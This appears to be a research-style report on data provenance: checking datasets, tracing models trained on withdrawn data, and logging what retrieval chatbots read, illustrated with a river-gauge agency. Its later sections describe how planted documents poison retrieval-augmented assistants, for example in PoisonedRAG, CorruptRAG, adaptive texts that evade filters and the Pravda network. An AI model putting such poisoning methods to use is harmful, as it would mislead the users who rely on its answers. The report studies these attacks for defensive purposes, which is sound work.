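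Checking data against an established database is least reliable for new research, because a genuine discovery will also disagree with the database. In the river archive, false alarms come from storms that fall between rain gauges. The river rises but the gauges record no rain, so a correct river reading looks wrong.

The comparison fails if the second source depends on the first. A weather service that republishes the agency's river levels will repeat the agency's mistakes, so the two sources will agree even when both are wrong. An adversary who knows which reference a team uses can also try to plant the same falsehood there, which is easiest if anyone can edit the reference.

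### Agreement across sources

With three or more sources, a consumer can accept the value that most of them give. Suppose there are three sources, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all three copied their figures from one place, the chance of error stays at 5%, and adding more copies does not reduce it.

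Published research can make copies of the same data look like independent support. In July 2026, according to Retraction Watch, researchers justified using the stroke data in a new preprint on the grounds that more than 100 articles had used it. They took that figure from Barnett's work, which counted the articles to show how far the problem had spread. A doctor who reads one of the 86 reviews may never learn which dataset the models came from. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect".

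An adversary who can publish the same claim under many names will win any vote that counts publications. Consumers should therefore count a claim's origins instead, which requires knowing where each source got its data.

A rule that follows the majority will also overwrite the only correct record of a local flood if the other records disagree with it. Repositories should investigate disagreements and never replace a disputed value automatically.

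### Expert review

An expert can reject a dataset for faults that automated checks for duplicates, gaps or outliers would miss. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, downloaded the autism photographs and saw at once that nobody could confirm the labels without identifying the children. The poses and lighting also varied enough to hide any real difference between the groups.

The agency should have a hydrologist review only the files that the other screens flag. At five minutes a file, she can check ten in under an hour. If a stricter screen flags 100 a day, the work takes more than eight hours, and she will start approving files without reading them.

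Experts also raise false alarms, usually by distrusting a result because it surprises them. A hydrologist who has never seen gauge 417 above three metres may dismiss a reading of 4.20 metres as a fault. She should have to give a reason that a colleague can test, such as a failed sensor calibration. Careful adversaries are hard for experts to catch because a well-written false document looks like a true one, and an expert will see only a tiny part of a large collection.

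Reviewers may also assume that someone else has looked at the data. The 125 stroke and diabetes studies appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Graham Walker, whose company makes clinical decision tools, wrote of the affair that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work". A journal can prevent this by requiring one named reviewer to open the dataset. Dominy reports that the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy employs full-time staff to validate new data before it enters the collection. A platform with hundreds of thousands of user uploads cannot validate them all this way, but it could validate medical datasets that attract many downloads.

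### Using provenance to admit and remove data

Provenance records cannot establish that a value is true, but they let a consumer reject data that nobody can check. Anyone who had asked when and where the stroke data was collected would have rejected it without opening the file. Asking takes much less work than screening, and it would have worked equally well against a more skilful fabrication with realistic gaps and no duplicates, as long as the fabricator had not invented an origin too. The conflicting accounts of the stroke data show why a consumer should also contact the clinic or agency named in a provenance record.

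Felix Ritchie, an economist who developed a widely used framework for research data, told Dominy that medicine needs a register of validated, ethical datasets. In the workflow Dominy outlines, experts collect the data, a third party certifies it, and a registry protects it with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Journals would then refuse papers that used any other data. The certification is the valuable part, because a blockchain would have preserved the autism labels whether or not they were true.

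A strict register would also exclude useful data. Elizabeth Green, a colleague of Ritchie's, gives the example of DermAtlas, an open collection of skin conditions that helps doctors diagnose very rare cases. A reasonable compromise is to allow unregistered data in exploratory research but not in tools that affect patients.

Language model developers cannot vet every website, but they can treat sources differently depending on who can write to them. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. These rules will discard many honest comments, but they suit the problem better than a quality filter because they limit how many documents one outsider can insert, however well written.

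Provenance is just as useful after a screen has failed. Suppose the agency learns on day 1,000 that 12 sensors from one faulty batch have been reading low since it installed them on day 401. If every file's record includes the sensor's serial number, a program can list the 7,200 affected files in seconds, and the forecasting team can remove only those. Without serial numbers, the team would have to search a million files for readings that are slightly too low, and would probably delete some accurate readings from real droughts.

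Removing a dataset from its host does not remove the copies. Kaggle had taken down the autism photographs by May 2022, but their creator put them on Google Drive, and other users' copies stayed on Kaggle until a journalist asked about them more than three years later. Kaggle tells an uploader why it has removed a dataset, but the page of the deleted stroke photographs shows visitors only an error message. A proper withdrawal notice should give visitors the reason and list the hash of every withdrawn file, so that anyone who holds a copy under another name can recognise it.

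## Linking a trained model to its training data

Withdrawing a file from an archive is much easier than finding the models already trained on it. A trained flood model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which river levels it was trained on. The developer therefore has to record during training which data the model uses, in a form that lets others check that it was the approved version. If part of the archive later proves wrong, the developer or others can use the same records to find the models trained on it.

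### Recalling the affected models

Suppose the agency discovers on day 1,000 that a contractor installed gauge 233 against the wrong reference mark, so every level the gauge has reported is half a metre too low. The agency withdraws the gauge's 1,000 files and publishes their hashes. The error might affect five models.

| Model | What its record lists | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| National flood model | Every file in release 950 | Affected by 950 withdrawn files |
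| Town flood model | The national model as its starting point, and 200 local files | Affected through the national model |
| University drought model | One table, which a script made from release 600 | Affected, provided the table's own record names release 600 |
| Northern flood model | Files from 300 northern gauges, which do not include gauge 233 | Not affected |
| Consultant's flood model | No record | Unknown |

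A search for the withdrawn hashes finds only the national model. To find the others, the search has to follow the links between records:

```
list = the 1,000 withdrawn files
repeat until the list stops growing:
    add each dataset whose record names anything on the list
    add each model whose record names anything on the list
```

The list includes the town model because it started from the national model. The search finds the drought model through release 600 and the university's table. It would also find an archive whose owner had filled gaps with the national model's estimates, and any model trained on that archive.

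The northern model is not recalled only because its record lists individual files. If the record listed only "release 950", the search would flag the model needlessly. The developer can avoid this without copying thousands of hashes by recording the release's Merkle root and the list of chosen gauges, as long as the agency keeps its old manifests public.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a bill of materials with the links needed for such a search. Each dataset, training program, set of trained parameters and finished system has its own signed record, with hashes linking it to whatever it came from. The same links can trace a security flaw in training software to the models built with it. They argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack these links, but their comparison is conceptual, and they did not test how many affected models a search would find. They also warn that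 "trusted" in the name does not mean secure.

### From a dataset hash to a signed model record

A developer who writes the bill of materials can leave out an embarrassing dataset. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, address this with a platform that trains the model itself and writes the record as it does so. The forecasting team would use it as follows:

1. A forecaster uploads a table of river levels, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. She cannot run her own code on the platform.
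2. The platform assigns the job to a worker program, which downloads the files into an isolated container.
3. The worker trains the model and notes the software versions and computing resources it uses.
4. After training, it computes a SHA-256 hash of every input and output, including the table, the starting model, the trained model and the logs.
5. It lists these hashes in a signed file that follows in-toto, a framework for recording each step in producing software.
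6. It writes a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, refers in it to the in-toto file, and signs it with the platform's private key.
7. It stores everything and returns the trained model and its record to the forecaster.

A town that later receives the flood model can check the signature with the platform's public key, then hash the model file and the table and compare both hashes with the record.

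Producing the record adds little time to training. On one consumer graphics card, it took about 0.4 seconds each time, while training took between 13 and 231 seconds depending on the number of passes. The platform is a proof of concept that uses TensorFlow and supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) from tables and images. It could handle a simple flood model but not a language model.

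Everyone who relies on the record has to trust the platform's operator, and all the platform's records depend on a single signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, which would be more convincing than a developer running it for its own models.

The record also doesn't guarantee that the model learned only from the listed table. The forecaster could upload a starting model that she had already trained on gauge 233's files. The record would contain that model's hash but not its history, because Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking records to future work. Their platform would also accept poisoned data in a valid format, because it checks a dataset's structure but not its quality or the intent behind it.

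### Training inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program at startup and can later sign a statement, called an attestation, that this program carried out a particular step on particular data. Verifiers then need less trust in whoever runs the computer.

Training large models also requires graphics processors (GPUs), and the protected area can include recent ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the CPU and the GPU each supply a signed report. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the reports pass verification.

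Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs to attest which data went into a model. If the dataset fits in protected memory, their program hashes it once as it loads. The 3-gigabyte river archive would fit easily. A larger dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where an intruder could change a file after the program had hashed it but before training reached it. The program therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the results together:

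```
T = h(x_1 || 1) × h(x_2 || 2) × ... × h(x_n || n)
```

The multiplication takes place in a finite number system, so the total stays the same length however many records there are. Like the sum in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, the total does not depend on how training shuffles the data. Each record's position is part of its hash, so the total changes if an intruder swaps two records on the disk. At the end, the processor signs a report containing the hashes of the data, the settings and the trained model.

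This total can confirm a list of files, but the agency would still need the list itself to find out whether gauge 233 was in the training data. The total's security also depends on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so the developer should keep ordinary hashes as well.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned one with 8 billion. They report that their measurements added less than 11% to the time for common operations. This figure compares runs with and without the measurements on the same protected machine, so it excludes any slowdown from the protection itself. Some data processing slowed down far more. Calculating a statistic over a collection of novels took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the program read the records from disk, but only about four seconds longer when the whole collection was in memory.

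A verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Someone also has to read the training program, because the attestation establishes only that a program with a certain hash ran. The design does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, which a developer could attempt when training on its own machines. The evidence is therefore stronger when an independent cloud company houses the computers.

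Many organisations have protected processors but GPUs without that protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a model entirely on the protected processors is often impractical. It proposes that the GPU do the heavy calculations and the processor repeat a random sample of them as a check. Like random checks of files, this would expose widespread cheating but could easily miss a single false step.

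### Proving each training step

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that every training step used approved data, and the verifier would not have to trust a platform or a chip manufacturer.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply this to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers each example, its label, and details such as its source and licence. For each step, the developer then proves three things: the examples came from that tree, the program calculated the change to the adapters correctly, and it applied the declared settings. A chain of hashes connects the steps:

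```
h_(t+1) = H(h_t || H(update_t) || rate_t || metadata_t)
```

Here h_t identifies the model before step t, and the rate controls how far the step moves the parameters. A developer who skipped a step or added an unlisted example could not complete the chain. Software then combines all the proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds.

Producing the proofs is much slower. On a server with four GPUs, proving each training step took 16.8 seconds with smaller adapters and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 or 87 hours, on top of the training itself. The simplified arithmetic that the proofs require also made the models slightly worse at predicting text, raising their perplexity by 2–3%. Akgül and colleagues don't state which model they fine-tuned or how large it was, so their timings are a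 poor guide to how long proving would take for others.

The proof starts from the original model's hash, so it does not cover how that model was trained. Even a perfect proof of the fine-tuning would not reveal whether the original model's developer had trained it on gauge 233's files.

Full training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is far more complex than producing an answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, an earlier system, on an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step for a large language model.

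Some proofs are faster but establish less. Liang and colleagues' system proves how well a model performs on test data that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. They estimate that the main calculations take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the proof does not identify the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports a proof of dataset provenance in 0.84 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. A proof that quick can hardly cover every training step, so it is weaker evidence that no other data was used.

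| Evidence | Who the verifier has to trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bill of materials | The platform or company that signs it | About 0.4 seconds per training run | Small models that trained in under four minutes |
| Protected hardware | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever has physical control of the machine | Under 11% extra time for common operations, plus the cost of the protection | Full training with 124 million parameters and fine-tuning with 8 billion |
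| Proof of every step | Only the proof software and its cryptography | 17 to 31 seconds per step for adapters | Single steps of full training with 10.1 million parameters, and adapters for a model of unstated size |

A signed bill of materials is enough for most recalls, because a developer who wants to fix its model has little reason to falsify the record. Protected hardware is worth the expense when the developer and the verifier have opposing interests, for example in a licence dispute.

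The forecasting team has an even simpler option because its data is public and its model is small. A sceptic can repeat the training with the same code and settings and compare the two models. Different chips may round numbers differently, so the results may not match to the last digit. If the team built its model from decision trees, as many people do for tabular data, it could use the method in *ZKBoost* (2026) to prove that the model came from a particular dataset without revealing the data. The team doesn't need that secrecy, however, because its river levels are already public.

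### When the hashes do not match

All three kinds of evidence depend on exact matching. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence as a key drawback of cryptographic methods. Even small formatting changes break the match, and most projects make larger ones. Before training, the forecasting team combines 950,000 files into one table, and the table's hash is not in the agency's manifest.

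The systems differ in how well they document the conversion of the data into a training table. The protected hardware can also run the conversion and attest to the hashes of the data before and after. Akgül and colleagues include a hash of the conversion code with each example. AIBoMGen covers only training, so its record would begin with the finished table. The team can document the missing step by publishing its conversion script and the release number, so that anyone can rebuild the table and check that the hash matches.

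No such record exists for data that people copy by hand. If a newspaper prints gauge 233's flood peaks and a language model learns them from the article, no hash will connect the model to the withdrawn files. Testing the model does not settle whether it trained on the data either, since Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word without having trained on them. A recall can therefore list models known to be affected, but it cannot certify that all the others are unaffected.

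### Disclosure that nobody can use

Shen and colleagues mainly criticize laws that make developers describe their training data. They identify three gaps: the required information is often too vague for its purpose, nobody checks it properly, and publishing it may not change what companies do.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. OpenAI's summary mentions publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A water agency could not use that summary to find out whether a model had been trained on data from gauge 233. The agency would need to ask the developer whether particular files were used, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that required developers to answer such questions.

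A bill of materials that lists file hashes closes this gap if outsiders can search it. But companies often keep their lists secret, and xAI sued to block the California law on the grounds that it exposes trade secrets. ZkAudit, a system described in the cryptography survey, might allow searches without revealing the full list. A developer commits cryptographically to its dataset and model, and an auditor can later request the result of a calculation on them with a proof that it is correct. The agency could ask whether any of 1,000 hashes was in the dataset without seeing the rest of the data. However, ZkAudit also has to prove that the model was trained on that dataset, and according to Liang and colleagues this took 328 seconds per training step for a model with only 3.5 million parameters.

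Even with better evidence, disclosure rules need someone to enforce them. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to American food labels. In a 1994 sample, the US food regulator found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped checking labels by random sampling. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and penalties are likely to be at most $2,500 per violation. A developer may find it cheaper to risk that penalty than to face the lawsuits that disclosure can invite. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. Signed records make false statements easier to expose, but a developer can still decline to produce them.

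The third gap matters less in a recall because consumers don't have to act. They don't need to understand a long list of datasets or have a better product to switch to. Each model's operator can have software check its records every night against the hashes of the data the agency has withdrawn, so the warning reaches the people who can retrain the model. This works only for operators who kept records and want to know about withdrawals, and the consultant in the example kept no records.

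### Why deletion is not enough

Deleting gauge 233's files from the repository does not change models already trained on them. The operator cannot simply subtract the files' effect, because each training step starts from the result of the one before.

For example, take a model with one parameter, its estimate of a river's usual level. It starts at 1.00 metre, and each reading moves it halfway towards that reading. The model sees a false reading of 4.00 and then a correct one of 1.20:

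```
trained on both:            1.00  →  2.50  →  1.85
false step subtracted:      1.85 - 1.50  =  0.35
trained without it:         1.00  →  1.10
```

The false reading raised the estimate by 1.50, but subtracting 1.50 at the end gives 0.35 instead of 1.10 because the correct reading had already offset part of the error. A real model has millions or billions of parameters and goes through thousands of such steps.

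Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Shen and colleagues warn that these methods do not guarantee what the model will produce afterwards. Akgül and colleagues outline a way to rewind the training, repeat the affected steps without the withdrawn data and prove the result, but they report no test of it. Rewinding could save little computation. If the national model trained on shuffled batches of 1,000 files, about 63% of the batches would contain at least one file from gauge 233, so the team would have to go back almost to the beginning.

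Retraining from scratch is the reliable remedy, and for small models it is quick. The longest run in the AIBoMGen tests took less than four minutes. A language model takes far more computation. As a rule of thumb, training requires six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, would therefore require about 2 × 10^22 operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, at a cost of about $42,000 if an hour is assumed to cost $3. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost a hundred times more, or about $4.2 million. The developer would also have to repeat any later fine-tuning and safety tests, and so would everyone who had built on the model.

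A team that expects withdrawals could divide the 1,000 gauges into ten groups, train a separate model on each group and average the models' forecasts. If gauge 233 were then withdrawn, the team would need to retrain only one of the ten models. However, each model would have less data to learn from, and the forecasts might be less accurate.

The national flood model is small enough to retrain immediately. Until the new version is ready, the team should warn users that forecasts near gauge 233 may be too low, and the town should do the same for its own model. The town can't retrain its model until the corrected national model is available.

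## Checking sources that an AI system consults while answering

The agency's chatbot doesn't need retraining after a correction, but the prepared copy of the archive that it searches can lose the dates, versions and signatures that the agency recorded. Researchers use the term retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for systems that search documents in this way to answer questions.

### From document to answer

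The chatbot's operator collects documents and splits them into passages, because a model works better with a few relevant paragraphs than with a whole archive. For each passage, a program computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about, and stores both in the index. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question, selects the passages (often five) with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. Some systems match keywords instead, or use both methods.

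| Step | How provenance gets lost | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A crawler takes in copies and imitations along with the original | Admit only listed sources, and verify signatures before indexing |
| Splitting | A passage loses its file name, date, units and version | Store these with every passage, with the file's hash |
| Indexing | The index keeps a passage after its source has changed | Re-index whenever the publisher's manifest changes |
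| Selecting | Old and new versions look alike to the search software | Filter by version and date before comparing meaning |
| Answering | The model blends several passages into one sentence | Show the user the exact file and version behind each figure |

Splitting files into passages usually does the most damage. Suppose each river file opens with a heading that gives the gauge, date, unit and peak, followed by 96 readings. If the software cuts the file into four passages, only the first has the heading. The third lists times and levels from 12:00 to 17:45 without identifying the gauge or date.

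The operator can prevent this by storing a record with each passage:

```
text:          12:00 3.61, 12:15 3.68, 12:30 3.74 ...
heading:       gauge 417, 14 March 2026, metres above gauge mark
file:          level-417-600, version 2, lines 50-73
release:       950, signature verified 2027-02-28T00:31:00Z
file hash:     41b7d2...
passage hash:  7ae350...
```

The file hash connects the passage to the agency's signed manifest. Because this hash covers the whole file, an auditor checking the passage has to fetch the file, cut out lines 50 to 73 and compare them with the stored text. The passage hash allows a quicker check for accidental damage inside the index. To catch tampering, the operator should also rebuild a sample of passages from the archive every night.

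### Old versions in the index

Embeddings are poor at distinguishing versions of the same document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the limit, so the software may select either.

*VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that stores a version label with each passage and filters passages by that label. The system answered 90% of a set of version-related questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It reads the label from the file name or heading when possible, and otherwise uses a language model to infer it from the text. If a publisher writes the version number in every file, the operator doesn't have to rely on that inference.

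*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets an assistant search only approved, current documents. In a test designed to make the software use outdated versions, this system passed on 97% of questions and a keyword search on 90–93%. The test had only 30 questions, so the difference is one or two answers, and the first author's company develops the system. The stronger argument for this approach is that the search software doesn't have to identify which version is newer.

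The operator should remove superseded passages from ordinary searches but keep the old files. Somebody may later need to know what the chatbot read.

### A question whose answer changed

At 08:15 on 27 February 2027, a resident asks the chatbot whether the river flooded her street on 14 March 2026. The chatbot searches an index built from release 949, which gives gauge 417 a peak of 2.40 metres for that date. Water reaches the street at 3.50 metres, so the chatbot answers no. At 09:41 the agency corrects the peak to 4.20 metres. It publishes the correction in release 950 just after midnight, and the chatbot's operator finishes re-indexing at 00:40. When a neighbour asks the same question later that morning, the chatbot answers yes.

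The chatbot gave the wrong figure for about 15 hours while the agency had the right one. The agency could shorten this period by publishing an extra signed release for each important correction and notifying the operator at once.

In June the resident complains. Asking the chatbot again won't help the investigator, because it now gives the corrected answer. The operator needs an entry like this from the time of the first question:

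```
asked:         2027-02-27T08:15:22Z
question:      Did the river flood the street at gauge 417
               on 14 March 2026?
search:        gauge 417, 2026-03-14
index:         built from release 949
passage 1:     level-417-600, version 1, lines 1-25
  file hash:   9c1e04...
passage 2:     datasheet-417, version 3, lines 12-18
  file hash:   d20b9f...
model:         flood-assistant 5.1, instructions version 12
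answer:        No. The river peaked at 2.40 m, and water
               reaches the street at 3.50 m.
```

The investigator fetches version 1 of the river file, confirms its hash against the manifest for release 949 and finds a peak of 2.40. The model therefore reported its source correctly, and the error was in the data. If the log entry had listed version 2, which has a peak of 4.20, the model would have misreported its source. Searching the log for 9c1e04 also shows who else received an answer that relied on the wrong file.

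The log has to list the passages because repeating the search may not find them again. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 searches repeatedly on an unchanging collection of 1,060 documents. For 80% of the searches, a common type of embedding search, which saves time by finding approximate matches, returned different documents from one run to the next. A keyword search returned the same documents every time.

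If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, using five passages for each, the file hashes take up only 1.6 megabytes a day. Hashes are enough here because the agency keeps every version of its files. For material from other websites, the operator must also save the text. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) proposes a common format for such logs, with one record for each passage, response from an outside tool, or step in the assistant's work. Residents may include personal details in their questions, so the operator should restrict access to the log.

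### Fixed snapshots and live connections

The chatbot could instead send each question to a live service. It would then have given the resident's neighbours the right answer from 09:41 onwards, but this approach has some drawbacks.

| | Fixed snapshot | Live connection |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | Up to a day, with nightly releases | Current |
| Same question asked twice | Same data until the next release | The figure may have changed |
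| Proof of origin | One signature covers every file | Often only a secure connection to the server |
| False value online for two hours | Missed, unless a release captures it | Reaches everyone who asks in that time |
| Source goes offline | The chatbot still works | The chatbot has no data |
| Reconstructing an old answer | File version and hash | A saved copy of the response |

The last row matters most for official statistics, because statistical offices revise them and a live service may not keep past editions. The assistant's operator therefore has to save each response from the service in full, with the query and the time.

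Sulpovar and colleagues point out that a log containing only a hash of a live source's response leaves an auditor without the evidence, so their system can also store the response itself. They say an auditor could use the stored response six months later, but by default the system deletes stored responses after 30 days unless a person has chosen to keep them. An operator who expects complaints or lawsuits needs a much longer retention period.

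The river chatbot should use both the signed nightly snapshot and live readings. Past levels rarely change, so the chatbot can take them from the snapshot. A resident who asks whether to move her car needs the current level, because relying on last night's figure could be dangerous. The chatbot should state the time of the reading and whether the agency has reviewed it.

### False documents in the collection

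Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested what happens when an attacker adds false documents to a collection. For each question the attacker chose, they picked a wrong answer and wrote five texts intended to make the model give it. The attacker could not see the collection or use the model and, in the main test, knew nothing about the search software. The attack succeeded for 97% of the chosen questions, even though the collection held 2,681,468 genuine texts.

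The size of the collection offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the software selects. Five false texts in a collection of 2.7 million can be all five of the passages the model reads. Unlike an attack through training data, this one works as soon as the texts are in the index. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted material can also persist across users' questions and sessions.

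A later attack, CorruptRAG (2025), used only one false text per question and succeeded 86–98% of the time on three standard question sets, according to *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The paper also summarises why early defences failed. Removing duplicates had no effect because each false text was different, and filters for unnatural writing did worse than chance because a language model had written the texts fluently.

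Mohanty and colleagues built a defence with three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the collection, the second ranks the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three companies' models. They tested it first with the original false texts from *PoisonedRAG*, then with versions adjusted to get past the first layer.

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) studied attacks in which an insider changes one number in a genuine government document. The study used a collection of 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax agency.

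| Test | Attacker's change | What the attacker knew or had | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, original texts | 5 texts added per question to 2.68 million | The question | 79% | 1% |
| Three layers, adjusted texts | 5 texts added per question to 2.68 million | The question and how the first layer works | 56% | 62% |
| Altered tax figures | One number in each of 430 altered passages | Valid credentials as an insider | 100% | 0% |

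In the first two rows, success means that the system gave the attacker's answer. In the third, it means that an altered passage went undetected.

The second row shows the most important result in the table. All 500 adjusted documents passed the first layer, and the other two layers did not make up for that failure. The three models mostly gave the same answers, but they had received the same false passages. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later layers to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were false. But one false passage in five gave the attacker a 13% success rate, and two in five gave 42%.

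As *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out, the underlying problem is that a filter that reads only the text is judging material the attacker wrote. One alternative is to get a separate answer from each passage and combine the answers, which limits the effect of any single false passage. This works when several independent documents answer the question, but not for the peak at gauge 417 on day 600, which only one file in the river archive gives.

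Altered numbers are especially hard to detect with embeddings. Patil changed a tax deduction by $50,000 and found that the embeddings of the original and altered passages had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A change from 4.20 to 2.40 would probably be just as hard to detect. Patil's program instead extracts each figure and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the collection. It also flags changes made outside the usual update season, such as a new tax threshold in June.

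Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, which makes the perfect score in the table less impressive. The program caught 69% of the changes when the attacker knew how it worked and wrote numbers in unusual ways. Comparing passages would not help with a river peak that appears only once, but the agency could adapt the seasonal check to flag any change to a file more than a month old.

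*RAGStress* (2026) compared four kinds of corruption across five models. False facts and contradictions did far more harm than numeric typos, and moderate contradictions could do more harm than obvious ones. The typo result offers little reassurance when a model looks up a figure in a data repository, because the number is the whole answer and the model has probably never seen it before. The same problem limits *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defence that removes conflicting or unsupported claims and supplements the remaining evidence with the model's existing knowledge.

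*RAGuard* (2026) reports that keyword search almost entirely resisted its false texts, even when they made up 30% of the collection. However, the researchers had designed those texts to fool embeddings, and an attacker who expected keyword search would write different ones. The researchers had also not yet tried the texts from *PoisonedRAG*.

All these experiments start with the attacker's material already in the collection. An operator who indexes only files that match the agency's signed manifest keeps an outsider's text out, however persuasive it is. For the river chatbot, this is a better first defence than any of the filters. It does not stop an insider, and it does not help an assistant that has to search the open web.

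### The Pravda network

The best-known case of planted web content is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots. They also reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave inconclusive replies in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

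*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study, found much less support for false claims. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two countries, repeating each question to collect 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and four of those used the links to support a false claim.

The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false as if they had repeated it. The Decoder's figures list debunked answers separately, so the last criticism is less convincing. The choice of questions probably matters, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 bad answers came from these five questions, their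 rate would be 13%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots, several weeks apart, and may have judged borderline answers differently.

NewsGuard and the academic researchers also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard describes a deliberate campaign to corrupt chatbots. The researchers blame data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered, because nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to very specific questions that matched the network's stories. These explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and the researchers accept that someone may create one artificially. Their study is too small to rule out a campaign, and NewsGuard's percentage does not prove that such a campaign worked.

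Both measurements are from early 2025, so neither rate describes current chatbots. The finding about narrow questions is more likely to last. Few reliable websites cover, for example, the flooding of one street, so a single false page could easily be the best match for a question about it. An assistant that searches the web should be able to say that it found no reliable source.

### Whether citations support the answer

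Users can check an answer only if its citations lead to the evidence. In a 2025 test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 31% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information (EBU, 2025, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

Two larger studies from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and reached very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected summaries for popular searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of these claims. They conflicted with about 4% and did not address the other 7%.

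Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 detailed health questions in September. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One of Google's summaries told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

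Unreadable web pages do not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the supporting text was missing from what they could download, which would raise their figure. Agnoli and colleagues excluded such cases. The health questions were long and often complex, which may have made them harder to answer from a single page. The programs that judged support also differed. Agnoli and colleagues' program matched human judgments on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it did not, so they corrected their estimate for its errors.

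In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests. The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. On three of the platforms, another 14–53% of claims matched pages that the assistant had retrieved but did not cite, and at least 15–20% matched nothing it had retrieved. Only 1–2% of citations had invented web addresses.

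An operator who logs only the citations shown to users would miss much of the evidence behind the answers, so the log has to include every passage the model received.

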